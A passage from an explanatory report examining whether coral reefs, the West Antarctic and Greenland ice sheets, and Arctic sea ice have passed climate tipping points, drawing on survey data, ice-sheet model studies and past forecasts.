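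The disagreement with the Exeter researchers is therefore smaller than the two headlines suggest, and some of the same people worked on both reports. The full assessment, *Status of Coral Reefs of the World* (González-Rivero, Dallison and colleagues, 2026), lists Melanie McField, who co-wrote Exeter's coral chapter, as a regional coordinator for the network and a co-author of the assessment's Caribbean chapter.

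### Where coral came back

The global average combines regions that have moved in opposite directions, as GCRMN's summary for policymakers shows.

| Region | Relative change in coral cover, 1980–2009 to 2020–2024 |
|---|---|
| ROPME Sea Area (the Persian Gulf and nearby waters) | −48.7% |
| Caribbean | −43.4% |
| Pacific | −18.3% |
| Australia | −10.9% |
| Brazil, East Asian Seas, Eastern Tropical Pacific, Red Sea and Gulf of Aden | No clear change |
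| South Asia | +16.2% |
| Western Indian Ocean | +43.0% |

Reefs in South Asia and the Western Indian Ocean were already in poor condition during the reference period, so the gains are less encouraging than they look. Much of the increase is coral returning to places that had lost it. That return is what matters for the question of tipping, though, because it means badly damaged reefs across whole regions were able to recover.

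Pearce-Kelly and colleagues point out that local coral deaths now merge into regional die-offs more than 1,000 kilometres across, including in the western Indian Ocean and on the Great Barrier Reef. Yet the western Indian Ocean had more coral in 2020–2024 than in the reference period, and coral on the Great Barrier Reef recently reached record highs, so a die-off of that size is not necessarily a tipping point.

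The Great Barrier Reef has since lost much of that gain. According to China Daily's *Great Barrier Reef suffers sharp coral decline* (2025), the Australian Institute of Marine Science reported in August 2025 that the reef's coral cover had fallen sharply to near the long-term average, and described the reef as newly volatile. Average cover is far from collapse, but a reef that swings between record highs and steep losses needs enough years without major disturbance to recover each time, and those years are becoming scarce.

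Coral cover is also an incomplete measure of a reef's condition. GCRMN warns in its summary that the mix of coral species can change, and fish can disappear, while the total amount of coral stays the same. A region with "no clear change" in coral cover may therefore have different and poorer reefs than it had in 1980.

### What if corals adapt?

Vogt-Vincent, McManus and Toonen (2026), in *Global coral reef collapse is not inevitable*, argue that the status of coral tipping points is uncertain. Vogt-Vincent's Oxford article of the same title sets out the main scientific objection. Climate models project at least eight degree heating weeks on reefs almost every year by the end of the century, even if warming stops at 2°C. But degree heating weeks are counted from a fixed historical temperature, so a forecast of coral deaths based on them assumes that corals never adapt.

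The assumption makes a large difference. On the reef in his example, four weeks at 30°C count as eight degree heating weeks, but they would count as four if the corals adapted so that stress began at 29°C instead of 28°C. Vogt-Vincent says corals already survive heat that caused serious mortality half a century ago. Pearce-Kelly and colleagues, who defend the 1.2°C threshold, accept that the measure may need adjusting as corals adapt and the most sensitive ones die out.

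To estimate how much adaptation could achieve, researchers need a model in which it can happen. Vogt-Vincent, Pringle and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropogenic climate change will likely outpace coral range expansion*, built one called CERES. It divides the world's shallow seas into about 88,000 patches and simulates four groups of coral in each, month by month. Two of the groups are typical of rich tropical reefs, and the other two represent hardier communities with fewer species. Each group has a preferred temperature, z, which evolves by natural selection:

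dz/dt = V × ∂g/∂z

Here g is the growth rate of the coral, including deaths, and V is the inherited variation in preferred temperature. Corals adapt quickly if they differ a lot from one another, or if a little extra heat tolerance greatly improves their survival. (The full model also slows adaptation where corals are rare and lets larvae bring in genes from other reefs.)

This kind of adaptation happens through the death of the less tolerant corals, so it involves large losses. The model sets V at 0.05 squared degrees. With that value, a month in which the water is 1°C hotter than the point where heat begins to kill reduces the cover of fast-growing reef corals by about 15 percent and raises the preferred temperature of the survivors by about 0.017°C. The sea surface over reefs warmed by 0.81°C between 1985 and 2025, or 0.02°C a year. Even with such a hot month every year, these corals would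 adapt slightly more slowly than the water warmed.

The full simulations lead to the same conclusion. The table gives the average results across 12 climate models, compared with 2010–2019.

| Emissions scenario | All coral by the end of the century | Reef corals by the end of the century | Low point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (SSP1-2.6) | −25% | −34% | About 2060 |
| Middle (SSP2-4.5) | −58% | −71% | By 2080 |
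| High (SSP5-8.5) | −92% | −96 to −100% | Almost zero by 2100 |

In the middle scenario, the projected loss of total coral ranges from 41 to 71 percent across climate models. Corals also can't spread to cooler seas in time, since less than 25 square kilometres of new reef is projected to form by 2100.

Vogt-Vincent says that reefs could begin recovering in the second half of the century if warming stays within 2°C, and the low-emission scenario is consistent with this. But recovery could take centuries to complete. In the middle scenario, total coral cover returns to its present level around 2500, assuming that the climate stops changing in 2100. By the IPCC's definition, a loss that takes four centuries to undo is irreversible on a timescale of decades or even a few centuries. Vogt-Vincent's prediction of recovery and the warning of irreversible loss from McField and her colleagues could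 therefore describe the same changes in coral cover.

The CERES results cast doubt on the idea of a tipping temperature, though. In the two-state model, a system that has tipped stays in its new state until the pressure falls well below the threshold. In CERES, the corals recover while the water is still warm, because they eventually evolve to tolerate the heat. The damage comes mostly from the speed of warming. In the middle scenario, the corals' preferred temperature lags about 1.5°C behind the water temperature in the second half of the century. If that is right, reefs have no single warming threshold, because the same amount of warming would do less harm if it happened more slowly.

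### How far to trust the recovery

CERES reproduces the recent decline in coral cover reasonably well, though if anything it slightly underestimates the loss. GCRMN's earlier data showed cover falling by 3.2 percentage points between 2005–2009 and 2015–2019, while the model gives a fall of 2.0 points, with a range of 1.0 to 3.4.

The model's treatment of recovery is harder to trust because it leaves out seaweed, as well as overfishing and pollution. Vogt-Vincent and colleagues defend these omissions by arguing that such pressures would only make it harder for corals to colonise new areas, which would strengthen their conclusion that reefs won't spread towards the poles in time. That is a fair defence for the question they asked. But whether reefs tip also depends on the feedback that could prevent recovery, which these omissions remove. The model therefore can't show that reefs will recover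 where seaweed has taken over.

Other choices in the model also favor corals. The standard version sets no upper limit on the heat that corals can evolve to tolerate, and the researchers acknowledge that a limit would mean greater losses in the tropics. They advise "considerable skepticism" about results beyond 2100, when most of the projected recovery occurs. But greater inherited variation would reduce the losses, and species whose larvae survive in unusually large numbers might avoid a major decline.

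Research on reef growth gives some support to both sides. In *The future remains bleak for corals*, Cornwall and Timmerman (2026) estimate that the world would lose only about 36 percent of its corals if their heat tolerance kept pace with the warming from low to moderate emissions. Otherwise, reefs would erode faster than they grow, even at those emissions. Planting heat-tolerant corals could prevent this only if it covered half of the world's reefs, which Cornwall and Timmerman consider unlikely. The researchers do not divide neatly into camps, since Cornwall also co-wrote both the CERES paper and the Pearce-Kelly paper that endorses the 1.2°C threshold.

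Mongabay's *Coral reefs could survive climate change but in altered state* (2024) describes an experiment that exposed small artificial reefs with eight Hawaiian coral species to future ocean conditions. The results suggested that reefs could survive in an altered form. Critics replied that such experiments don't fully reproduce real reefs or test the effects of further shocks.

Researchers who expect collapse can argue their case without denying that corals adapt. Pearce-Kelly and colleagues note that the ocean takes roughly 25 to 50 years to show most of the warming that a given level of greenhouse gas will cause. Reefs have therefore not yet been exposed to all the warming that current levels will bring, and a survey from 2024 can look reassuring too soon. They also cite fine-scale projections of a complete loss of coral at 2°C, and research that found little difference in coral survival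 whether warming stays at 2°C or peaks there and falls back to 1.5°C.

The delay is a strong reason to expect further losses, but it is weaker evidence that reefs have already tipped, because it concerns heat that has yet to arrive and that depends partly on future emissions. The projections of complete loss are only as reliable as their assumptions about adaptation, and Vogt-Vincent's criticism applies to any that use a fixed threshold. Researchers agree that reefs will decline severely this century. They don't yet know whether reefs will be able to recover afterwards, and nobody has tested that with a global model that includes both evolution and seaweed.

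### One tipping point or thousands?

Reefs with different local thresholds could decline smoothly as a group even if each reef tips abruptly. How smoothly they decline depends on how much the thresholds differ.

If the thresholds of individual reefs followed a bell curve centred on 1.5°C of global warming, with a standard deviation of 0.3°C, 37 percent of reefs would have tipped at 1.4°C and 63 percent at 1.6°C. The total would rise gradually as the world passed 1.5°C. With a standard deviation of 0.1°C, the figures would be 16 and 84 percent, so most reefs would tip within a fifth of a degree. In the global total, this second case would look like a single tipping point, even though no reef had any effect on another.

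A true global tipping point also requires the loss of some reefs to make others more likely to fail. The obvious way this could happen is through larvae, because a dead reef no longer supplies young corals to its neighbours. But Vogt-Vincent and colleagues found no meaningful link in CERES between how well larvae connected a reef to others and how that reef fared. In earlier models, larvae from distant, warmer reefs could help corals adapt, so the question isn't settled.

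The surveys fit a wide spread of local thresholds better than a narrow one. After the same four global bleaching events, coral cover is down by more than 40 percent in two regions, unchanged in four and up in two. Vogt-Vincent likewise expects reef-building corals to persist in the Indo-Pacific but is more worried about the Atlantic. The case that reefs have tipped is strongest in parts of the Caribbean, where coral has declined for decades and seaweed has replaced it. For the world as a whole, stating what share of reefs have tipped would be more informative than saying whether "reefs" have.

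### The El Niño of 2026

The next test, an El Niño, has already begun. El Niño is a periodic weakening of the winds along the equator that warms the Pacific and raises temperatures worldwide. Jérémy Wicquart, who co-edited the GCRMN assessment, told Hobson that a strong El Niño usually brings a global bleaching event. Manuel González-Rivero, the assessment's lead author, expects that many reefs damaged in 2024 will have had little more than a year to recover before this El Niño hits them, according to GCRMN's *Marine heatwaves are closing the window for coral reef recovery* (2026).

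In September 2026 the effect on reefs was still mostly a forecast, and Hobson reported that the hottest water would probably come in 2027. The surveys that follow could help settle the argument about adaptation. If a given number of degree heating weeks kills less coral than it did in 2024, the survivors are more tolerant, either because they have adapted or because the weakest corals are gone. If reefs that escape the heat for several years still don't regrow, it will be much harder to blame the decline on too little time to recover.

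## Have the ice sheets of West Antarctica and Greenland passed a point of no return?

The ice sheets have probably not passed a point of no return yet, although the present climate appears warm enough to take parts of West Antarctica past one within a few centuries. In 2014, more than a decade before the Exeter declaration, scientists first announced that glaciers there had passed one, and other researchers have been testing the claim since. Because ice responds much more slowly than coral, the evidence comes mostly from satellites, maps of the rock beneath the glaciers, and computer models.

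### How a retreat can sustain itself

The West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 metres, and most of it rests on rock well below sea level. The ice flows slowly towards the coast, lifts off the bed at the grounding line and becomes a floating ice shelf. Where the shelf rubs against the sides of a bay or catches on a rise in the seabed, it holds back the ice behind it, an effect glaciologists call buttressing.

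Marine ice sheet instability can then develop in five steps:

1. Warm water from the deep ocean reaches the underside of the ice shelf and thins it.
2. The thinner shelf holds back less ice, so the glacier speeds up, stretches and becomes thinner too.
3. Ice near the grounding line becomes light enough to float, and the grounding line moves inland.
4. If the bed deepens inland, the new grounding line lies in deeper water, where only thicker ice can touch the bottom.
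5. Thicker ice flows out faster, so the glacier thins further and the grounding line retreats again.

Warm water starts the retreat. As the ice retreats into deeper water, it flows faster, which causes further retreat, so the process can continue even if the water gets no warmer.

The loop is powerful because ice flow increases steeply with thickness. In 2007 the mathematician Christian Schoof worked out how steeply for an idealised ice sheet without buttressing. A rough version of the argument uses only h, the thickness of the ice at the grounding line, and u, its speed there.

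- Ice that begins to float spreads under its own weight at a rate proportional to h³.
- Spreading makes the ice thinner towards the sea. Its thickness falls by an amount proportional to h⁴/u for each metre travelled, since fast ice has less time to thin along the way.
- Gravity pulls the ice seaward with a force proportional to its thickness times that slope, or h⁵/u.
- Friction with the bed balances the pull. In a standard description of sliding, friction rises with the cube root of the speed, u^(1/3).

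If h⁵/u is proportional to u^(1/3), then the ice's speed, u, is proportional to h^3.75, where h is its thickness. The amount of ice crossing each metre of grounding line is thickness times speed, so it rises as h^4.75. Ice that is 10 percent thicker moves about 43 percent faster, and about 57 percent more of it reaches the sea, but snowfall on the glacier does not increase to match.

On a bed that rises inland, the same relationship stabilises the ice sheet. If the grounding line retreats, it reaches shallower water, the flow slows, and snowfall can rebuild the ice.

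### What can stop it

A retreat can stop, at least for a while, if the ice reaches a ridge in the bed or a narrower valley, where the sides resist its flow more, or if an ice shelf reattaches to the coast or seabed. Melting slows if less warm water reaches the shelf. More snow would also help, but its effect would be limited.

Buttressing matters most in judging whether a tipping point has been crossed. In Schoof's idealised ice sheet, a grounding line cannot be stable on a bed that deepens inland. But *The stability of present-day Antarctic grounding lines* (Hill, Urruty and colleagues, 2023) points out that a buttressed grounding line can be, and that most of Antarctica's ice shelves provide some buttressing. Rough or very weak beds further complicate the question of stability. A glacier retreating down an inland slope may therefore be undergoing the instability, or it may be responding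 to warmer water and stop retreating when the warming stops.

### The two papers of 2014

The first declaration rested on two studies of the glaciers that flow into the Amundsen Sea in West Antarctica. One measured the glaciers' retreat, and the other simulated the future of Thwaites Glacier, the most worrying of them.

Rignot, Mouginot and colleagues (2014), in *Widespread, rapid grounding line retreat of Pine Island, Thwaites, Smith, and Kohler glaciers*, used radar from two European satellites to track the grounding line, where the ice begins to float. Tides lift floating ice but not grounded ice, so images taken a few days apart show the boundary between them. Between 1992 and 2011, the grounding line retreated 31 kilometres at the centre of Pine Island Glacier, 14 kilometres along the fast-flowing core of Thwaites, and about 35 kilometres on Smith and Kohler. Smith's grounding line retreated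 at 1.8 kilometres a year, faster than the ice moved towards the sea.

The team also mapped the bed in more detail by combining measurements of the ice's thickness, speed and direction. By 2011, Pine Island rested on a bed 400 metres deeper than in 1992, and Smith on one 800 metres deeper. Depth speeds up melting because ice melts at a lower temperature under higher pressure. For Smith, the added depth had the same effect as warming the water by 0.6°C.

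The researchers found no major obstacle upstream to further retreat. They found two or three ridges a few hundred metres high under Thwaites, which might slow it temporarily, and a bed that rises inland under Kohler's western branch. They concluded that the sector, which holds enough ice to raise sea level by 1.2 metres, "is undergoing a marine ice sheet instability".

The retreat is beyond dispute and has continued. Scheuchl, Mouginot and colleagues (2016) found that Smith Glacier's grounding line was retreating by 2 kilometres a year. *Rapid glacier retreat rates observed in West Antarctica* reports sustained retreat of the Pope, Smith and Kohler glaciers since 2014, even after correction for tides, which can shift a grounding line by kilometres.

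Satellites cannot measure how far the glaciers would have retreated if the ocean had stopped delivering extra heat. Rignot's team suspected a common trigger, such as a pulse of warm water in the early 2000s, because the Pine Island and Smith glaciers retreated at almost the same time. The conclusion that the retreat is unstable depends on the shape of the bed and on the judgement that buttressing was unlikely to increase.

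Simulations can hold the ocean steady, which is what Joughin, Smith and Medley (2014), in *Marine Ice Sheet Collapse Potentially Under Way for the Thwaites Glacier Basin*, did. Thwaites rests on a sill about 600 metres below sea level, but 60 to 80 kilometres inland the bed drops to more than 1,200 metres. Doubling the thickness in Schoof's formula multiplies the flow by about 27. (The formula ignores buttressing, so this shows the strength of the feedback and isn't a forecast.)

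Joughin and his co-authors set up a model of the glacier to match its speed and grounding line in about 1996. They applied melting that increased with depth, scaled by a factor m. At m = 1, the ice shelf initially lost 32 billion tonnes a year, close to an estimate for the early 1990s. At m = 4, it lost an average of 84 billion tonnes a year from 1996 to 2013, in line with estimates of 69 to 97 billion.

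In one pair of runs, the researchers fixed the glacier's speed so that it could not respond to melting. The grounding line then retreated by almost the same amount at m = 1 and m = 4. When the glacier was free to speed up, stronger melting caused much greater retreat. In this model, melting causes retreat mainly by weakening the ice shelf, which lets the ice behind it speed up.

The team treated ice loss equivalent to 1 millimetre of sea-level rise a year as the start of rapid collapse, because much larger losses usually followed within a few years. The table gives the simulation year in which each run reached that rate. The last column assumes that the ice shelf's edges weaken as the shelf grows, so the shelf holds back less ice.

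| Melting factor, m | Standard model | Weaker shelf edges |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | After year 1,000 | After year 1,000 |
| 1 | 870 | 573 |
| 2 | 460 | 342 |
| 3 | 343 | 253 |
| 4 | 292 | 212 |

This is the source of the widely quoted range of 200 to 900 years. Losses add less than a quarter of a millimetre a year to sea level for the first century, so a collapsing Thwaites would appear to be in moderate decline for several generations. Increasing snowfall by 20 percent over a century delayed the large losses by just under a decade at the highest melt rate.

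Joughin and colleagues concluded that, except possibly in the lowest-melt case, "early-stage collapse has begun". Melting in each run followed a fixed rule, with no further ocean warming, so the result supports the claim that self-sustaining change has begun, but it doesn't show that the loss is irreversible. In two runs, the team applied strong melting for 100 years and then cut it to m = 1. The loss slowed but remained greater than if melting had been at m = 1 from the start. Because m = 1 itself leads to rapid collapse after 870 years, these runs didn't test whether an even colder ocean would save the glacier.

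The paper says full collapse of the sector "may be inevitable" and that stabilisation is hard to foresee unless the warm water recedes enough to bring melting well below its present level. It also says the simulations are not a projection of sea level, because they are not connected to a model of the climate or of the ocean beneath the shelf. Pidcock reported for the climate news site Carbon Brief that the scientists were more certain about how the ice would behave than about the timing.

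### From "unstable" to "point of no return"

On 12 May 2014, NASA announced the results of Rignot's team in much stronger language. NASA JPL's *West Antarctic Glacier Loss Appears Unstoppable* (2014) describes the glaciers as in an "irreversible state of decline", with nothing to stop them from melting into the sea. It quotes Rignot as saying they "have passed the point of no return" and that the end of the sector "appears to be inevitable".

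The paper does not contain the phrase "point of no return". It argues that the glaciers are unstable and that nothing in the landscape ahead is likely to stop their retreat. Such instability means that retreat would continue under present conditions. A point of no return would also mean that a colder ocean could not save the glaciers, a possibility the researchers did not examine. The announcement describes all the glacier beds as sloping deeper inland, but the paper makes an exception for Kohler's western branch. The announcement also omits the ridges under Thwaites that the paper mentions.

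The strong words came from Rignot, the lead scientist, not from a press office. He may have meant that no plausible change in the ocean would come in time. That is a reasonable opinion, but it depends on a forecast of human behaviour and ocean currents that his measurements could not provide.

The announcement from Joughin's university, the University of Washington, was closer to his paper. According to *West Antarctic ice sheet collapse is under way* (2014), collapse "appears to have already begun" and Thwaites will probably disappear within centuries, raising the sea by nearly 2 feet (about 60 centimetres). The rest of the ice sheet, which Thwaites helps to hold in place, could add another 3 to 4 metres. A short summary attached to the record of Joughin and colleagues' paper makes a stronger claim than the paper does. It calls "rapid and irreversible collapse" likely within 200 to 1,000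 years, although the study did not test whether the collapse could be reversed.

### Is the retreat already unstable?

Hill and colleagues ran the first systematic test of the 2014 claim nine years later, using three computer models of the whole Antarctic ice sheet, each run by a separate team. The test works like pushing a ball to see whether it rolls back, which shows whether it was resting in a hollow or on top of a hill.

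With two of the models, the researchers first adjusted the balance of snowfall and melting until the grounding lines stayed at their present positions. They then briefly increased the melting under the ice shelves, which pushed the grounding lines slightly inland. When they removed the extra melting, the grounding lines moved back toward their starting positions. In the third model, the ice was already drifting, as the real ice is, so the researchers compared a disturbed run with an undisturbed one. The two runs stayed close.

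They concluded that the present retreat is "not yet irreversible or self-sustained". If they are right, the warm ocean is still driving the retreat, and Rignot's diagnosis was premature. The journal's summary for general readers, The Cryosphere's *The stability of present-day Antarctic grounding lines* (2023), repeats this finding without overstating it, unlike NASA's 2014 announcement.

The test is limited by the fact that the real ice sheet is losing mass, so for two of the three models the team had to invent a climate in which it would not. The largest adjustments were in the Amundsen Sea region, which is the area in dispute, and the team assumed that the adjustments had not moved the critical thresholds. The third model needed no such adjustment and produced the same result, which makes it less likely that the adjustments caused it. In The Cryosphere's *Review of a manuscript* (2022),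 a referee on an earlier draft accepted that the simulated grounding lines returned but complained of "several misconceptions and self-contradictions". The team revised the paper before it was published.

The experiments also tracked the ice for only a limited period after each push, so they describe the present position of the grounding lines but do not show where the present climate is taking them.

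### Where the present climate leads

Reese, Garbe and colleagues (2023), many of whom also worked on Hill's study, took up that question in a companion paper. They first calibrated how strongly melting responds to a warmer ocean. One degree of ocean warming adds about 15 metres of melting a year under Dotson Ice Shelf, in the Amundsen Sea, but about 1 metre under Filchner–Ronne Ice Shelf, elsewhere on the coast. This difference helps explain why the Amundsen Sea glaciers are the first to cause alarm.

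The team simulated the ice sheet from 1850 to 2015, then ran the model for another 10,000 years with the climate held constant. If the ice retreated a long way, they returned the climate to pre-industrial conditions for 20,000 years to see whether it would recover. They repeated the simulations with different settings for the uncertain parts of the model.

In simulations by Reese and colleagues, Thwaites Glacier retreated irreversibly with every combination of model settings they accepted, and Pine Island Glacier did so with some of them. But the irreversible phase began after 300 to 500 years at the earliest, and until then a return to pre-industrial conditions would still have prevented it. They write that "the region has not tipped yet".

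This claim of irreversibility is unusually complete because it includes both a period, 20,000 years, and the conditions under which the ice fails to recover. The results also suggest a slower collapse than Joughin's results do. The ice loss peaks at 0.9 millimetres of sea level rise a year, below the rate Joughin's team used to mark the start of rapid collapse, and adds no more than 8 centimetres by 2300.

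The two papers of 2023 can both be right, even though one finds the grounding lines stable and the other finds that Thwaites will collapse. The two-state model from earlier, dx/dt = x − x³ + p, shows how. Its lower resting state vanishes once the pressure p exceeds 0.385. Suppose that p is 0.4 and the system has drifted from −1 to −0.7. If p stays at 0.4, the system will go all the way to the upper state, which corresponds to what Reese's team found. Hill's team in effect lowered the pressure until the system stood still where it was, which here takes a p of 0.357, then nudged it. The system returns to −0.7 after a small nudge, and the same test would give the same result at any position below about −0.58. If p fell to zero, the system would slide back to −1.

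West Antarctica seems to be in a similar position, with the climate past the threshold but the ice not yet far enough along for its own feedbacks to take over. "Self-sustaining change has begun" is therefore an awkward description, because warm water is still pushing the glaciers toward a different state. It is better to say that the glaciers are "committed" to reaching that state if the climate stays as it is.

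The climate in these simulations stopped warming in 2015, but the real climate has kept warming, so the irreversible phase could start sooner. Returning the climate to pre-industrial conditions saved the ice in the simulations, but keeping warming at 1.5°C would not restore those conditions.

Once the ice has gone, getting it back would take even more cooling. Hill's paper describes simulations of the whole ice sheet by Garbe and colleagues (2020), in which West Antarctic grounding lines began to retreat at around 1 to 2°C of global warming. They returned to their modern positions only when the climate was at least 1°C colder than before industrialisation. This gap of 2 to 3°C is an example of hysteresis. Rosier and colleagues (2021) found three separate tipping points for Pine Island alone.

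### What later studies add

Research since 2023 has mostly strengthened the case that West Antarctica is committed to long-term collapse. The University of Exeter researchers cite two 2025 studies, by van den Akker and colleagues and by Chandler and colleagues, as further evidence that this is true at or near current temperatures. Each additional fraction of a degree makes an earlier start to the collapse more likely. Bett and colleagues (2024) suggest that part of the Amundsen Sea sector may already have passed a tipping point, which conflicts with Hill's result. The Exeter researchers mention the conflict in brackets in their chapter but do not try to resolve it.

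Stokes and colleagues (2025) combined evidence from past warm periods, measurements of present ice loss and models, and argued that current warming is already enough to cause substantial loss of ice sheets. To prevent it, they propose a long-term warming limit of 1°C or lower. Their argument implies that warming has passed a dangerous level, but they do not assert that any glacier has begun to collapse on its own.

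The geological record supports them, with evidence that West Antarctica collapsed in earlier warm periods, including the last one before the present, roughly 125,000 years ago. In one model of a warm period about 3 million years ago, the ice sheet collapsed with only 0.5 to 1°C of ocean warming above pre-industrial levels. But these warm periods lasted thousands of years, so they are a better guide to where the ice would end up than to whether it has already tipped.

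| Study | Main finding | What it implies about "crossed" |
|---|---|---|
| Rignot and colleagues, 2014 | Fast retreat over beds that mostly deepen inland, with few obstacles | Self-sustaining change has begun |
| Joughin and colleagues, 2014 | Thwaites keeps retreating without further ocean warming | Self-sustaining change has begun |
| Hill and colleagues, 2023 | Grounding lines return after a brief disturbance | Self-sustaining change has not begun |
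| Reese and colleagues, 2023 | Thwaites eventually collapses in a constant climate | Collapse is committed but not yet irreversible |
| Bett and colleagues, 2024 | Part of the Amundsen Sea sector may have tipped | Self-sustaining change may have begun |
| van den Akker and colleagues, 2025 | Long-term collapse at or near current temperatures | Collapse is committed |
| Stokes and colleagues, 2025 | Present warming can cause substantial loss | Warming exceeds a safe level |

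None of these studies shows that the loss is already irreversible. Warming also has not passed the top of the threshold range, which the Exeter researchers put at 1 to 3°C for West Antarctica.

Models could be wrong about the timing in either direction. Most leave out processes that might speed up the retreat, such as seawater creeping under the edge of the grounded ice. One study found that the behaviour of water at the base of the glaciers could make tipping happen up to 40 years earlier. Retreat could also speed up if an ice shelf broke up and left a cliff so tall that it collapsed under its own weight, exposing another. Nobody has observed such a chain of collapses in Antarctica, and results from three models published in 2024 suggested that West Antarctica is less vulnerable to it than scientists had feared.

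### Greenland melts from the top

Greenland's main feedback is that its surface sinks into warmer air as it melts, which speeds up the melting. Most of its ice doesn't depend on a floating shelf to hold it in place.

A short calculation gives a feel for the pace. Suppose that the air warms by 0.6°C for every 100 metres the surface sinks, and that each degree melts another half metre of ice a year. If s is the initial thinning rate in metres a year, and D is the total drop in metres, then

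dD/dt = s + 0.003 × D

If a surface starts sinking at 0.1 metres a year, it sinks by 100 metres in 1,000 years without the feedback. With the feedback, it sinks by about 640 metres and is thinning at 2 metres a year by the end. The difference is small after the first century, though, when the surface has sunk by 10 metres without the feedback and 12 metres with it. These values are illustrative, and the equation leaves out snowfall and the flow of ice from the interior, which can offset a modest amount of melting. Greenland tips only if the warming is too great for snowfall and ice flow to make up the loss.

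The University of Exeter researchers put that threshold between 0.8 and 3.4°C of global warming. They raised the top of the range from 3.0°C because Petrini and colleagues (2024) found near-complete melting only at 3.2 to 3.4°C. The world has warmed by 1.4°C, which is inside the range but well below the top. In the 2022 review's terms, tipping is therefore at least "possible", but such a wide range is little help in judging whether it has happened.

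Greenland's past suggests that the danger to its ice sheet depends on how long warmth lasts as well as how warm it gets. The ice sheet may have collapsed about 400,000 years ago, in a warm period that may have been up to 2°C warmer than pre-industrial times. It lost less ice in the warm period that began 130,000 years ago, when temperatures reached perhaps 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. The University of Exeter researchers think the larger loss probably came from a longer spell of warmth rather than the slightly higher peak, although both temperatures are very uncertain.

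The Greenland ice sheet would take between 1,000 and 10,000 years to collapse, so by the overshoot rule a few decades above the threshold need not lead to collapse. But the longer the world takes to cool again, the more ice will melt. In a climate model used by Höning and colleagues (2024), the ice sheet could no longer fully regrow at pre-industrial greenhouse gas levels once melting in the south had removed enough ice to raise sea level by 0.4 metres, about 6 percent of the ice sheet's total of 7 metres. Full regrowth then required even lower greenhouse gas levels and tens of thousands of years.

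### Thirty centimetres already on the way

Some of Greenland's future ice loss may be unavoidable whatever happens to emissions. The Exeter chapter cites a 2022 estimate by Box and colleagues that this loss would raise sea level by about 30 centimetres.

This committed loss does not prove that Greenland has tipped. An ice sheet that grew in a colder climate is too large for a warmer one and will shrink until snowfall and losses balance again. The committed 30 centimetres of sea-level rise represents about 4 percent of Greenland's ice, and the ice sheet could lose that much and then settle at a slightly smaller size. Tipping would mean that most of the remaining ice is lost too.

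Still, 30 centimetres is close to the 40 centimetres at which Höning's simulated ice sheet could no longer recover fully. The two figures come from different methods, and Höning's applies to melting in the south, so we can't simply subtract one from the other. But they suggest that modest further losses might be enough to make Greenland's recovery very difficult. Between 2010 and 2022, Greenland lost an average of 196 cubic kilometres a year, enough to raise sea level by roughly half a millimetre a year if all of it was solid ice. At that rate, a 30-centimetre rise would take about 600 years. Other researchers have found possible early-warning signals in Greenland's melt records.

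### What the 2025 report can mean by "may have crossed"

The opening key messages of the University of Exeter report include the statement that parts of the polar ice sheets "may also have crossed" their tipping points. The chapter that reviews the ice research has a more cautious key message, that ice sheets have tipping points and "have been at risk since at least 1°C of global warming". As with reefs, the high confidence attached to that message applies only to whether ice sheets can tip.

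The chapter also states that at current temperatures a partial collapse of West Antarctica "may already be unavoidable in the long term", citing Reese and colleagues. Their paper describes the collapse as "not inevitable yet". The two statements are compatible only if "at current temperatures" means that temperatures never come back down. A reader who misses that condition will mistake a warning about staying at 1.4°C for a report that the collapse is already unavoidable.

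The chapter cites no study that finds Greenland has already crossed a tipping point. The case that the ice sheets "may have" crossed one therefore depends on West Antarctica, mainly the Amundsen Sea glaciers, where researchers disagree about whether the instability has begun.

The wording "may have crossed" is defensible as a precaution. The same researchers consider even 1°C too high to be a safe long-term limit for West Antarctica and suggest 0.5°C, a level the world passed long ago. But the wording leaves out the ice models' most useful finding. The present climate is probably warm enough to destroy Thwaites Glacier, though a return to pre-industrial conditions within the next few centuries could probably still save it.

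## What became of the claim that Arctic sea ice had tipped?

The claim has not held up. In 2005 two researchers proposed that Arctic sea ice had passed a tipping point, and after a record melt in 2007 several scientists expected ice-free summers within about a decade. Summer ice now covers about a third less ocean than in the early 1980s, but it has not vanished, and most later research suggests that it would grow back if the climate cooled. Sea ice is frozen seawater that melts and regrows every year, so researchers could test a claim of tipping much sooner than they can for Thwaites Glacier.

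### The claim of 2005

Lindsay and Zhang (2005), in *The Thinning of Arctic Sea Ice, 1988–2003*, used a computer model of the ice and ocean, corrected with observations of ice cover and drift. In the model, the average thickness of Arctic ice fell by 1.31 metres, or 43 percent, after 1988.

They thought decades of gradual warming had made the ice vulnerable by leaving each winter's new ice thinner at the start of summer. Then, in 1989, wind patterns over the Arctic and North Pacific shifted and flushed some of the old, thick ice out of the Arctic Ocean, leaving more open water in summer. Ice reflects most sunlight, whereas dark water absorbs most of it, so the ocean warmed, which melted more ice and made the following winter's ice thinner. This is the ice–albedo feedback, albedo being the share of sunlight that a surface reflects.

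They concluded that "1989 does represent a tipping point", meaning that self-sustaining change had begun, because the thinning continued after the wind patterns returned to near normal in the 1990s. They could offer this only "as a hypothesis" until there were more observations. They also acknowledged that they had deliberately started their 16-year period at a peak in thickness.

The publicity was more careful than NASA's 2014 announcement about the West Antarctic glaciers. *Scientists believe open water in summer has become key to declining arctic* (2005) reported that the pair believed a tipping point had been reached, but called their explanation a hypothesis. The University of Washington's *Open water in summer is key to declining arctic ice researchers believe* (2005) quoted Lindsay as saying, "Only time will tell."

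### The forecasts that followed

In September 2007, Arctic sea ice shrank to 4.13 million square kilometres, then the smallest extent on record. *Could all Arctic ice be gone by 2012?* (Borenstein, 2007) reported that some scientists feared global warming had passed "an ominous tipping point". Forecasts of ice-free summers multiplied, and another record low in 2012 prompted more.

Jay Zwally, a NASA climate scientist, gave a date of 2012 in *Ominous Arctic Melt Worries Experts*. Wieslaw Maslowski of the US Naval Postgraduate School projected 2013, according to *Arctic summers ice-free 'by 2013'* (Amos, 2007). The later forecasts in the table come from *Do we know when the Arctic will be sea ice-free?* (Payne, 2012). "Ice-free" usually means less than 1 million square kilometres, because some thick ice is likely to survive along the coasts of Canada and Greenland.

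| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Forecast for summer ice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Zwally, NASA | 2007 | Nearly gone by 2012 "at this rate" | A record low in 2012, but about half the 1979–2000 average remained |
| Wieslaw Maslowski, Naval Postgraduate School | 2007 | Gone by 2013 | More ice than in 2012 |
| Peter Wadhams, University of Cambridge | 2012 | "All gone by 2015" | About 4.14 million square kilometres in 2016 |
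| Mark Drinkwater, European Space Agency | 2012 | Possibly gone within the decade, if 2012's rate of melting continued | 2012 is still the record low |
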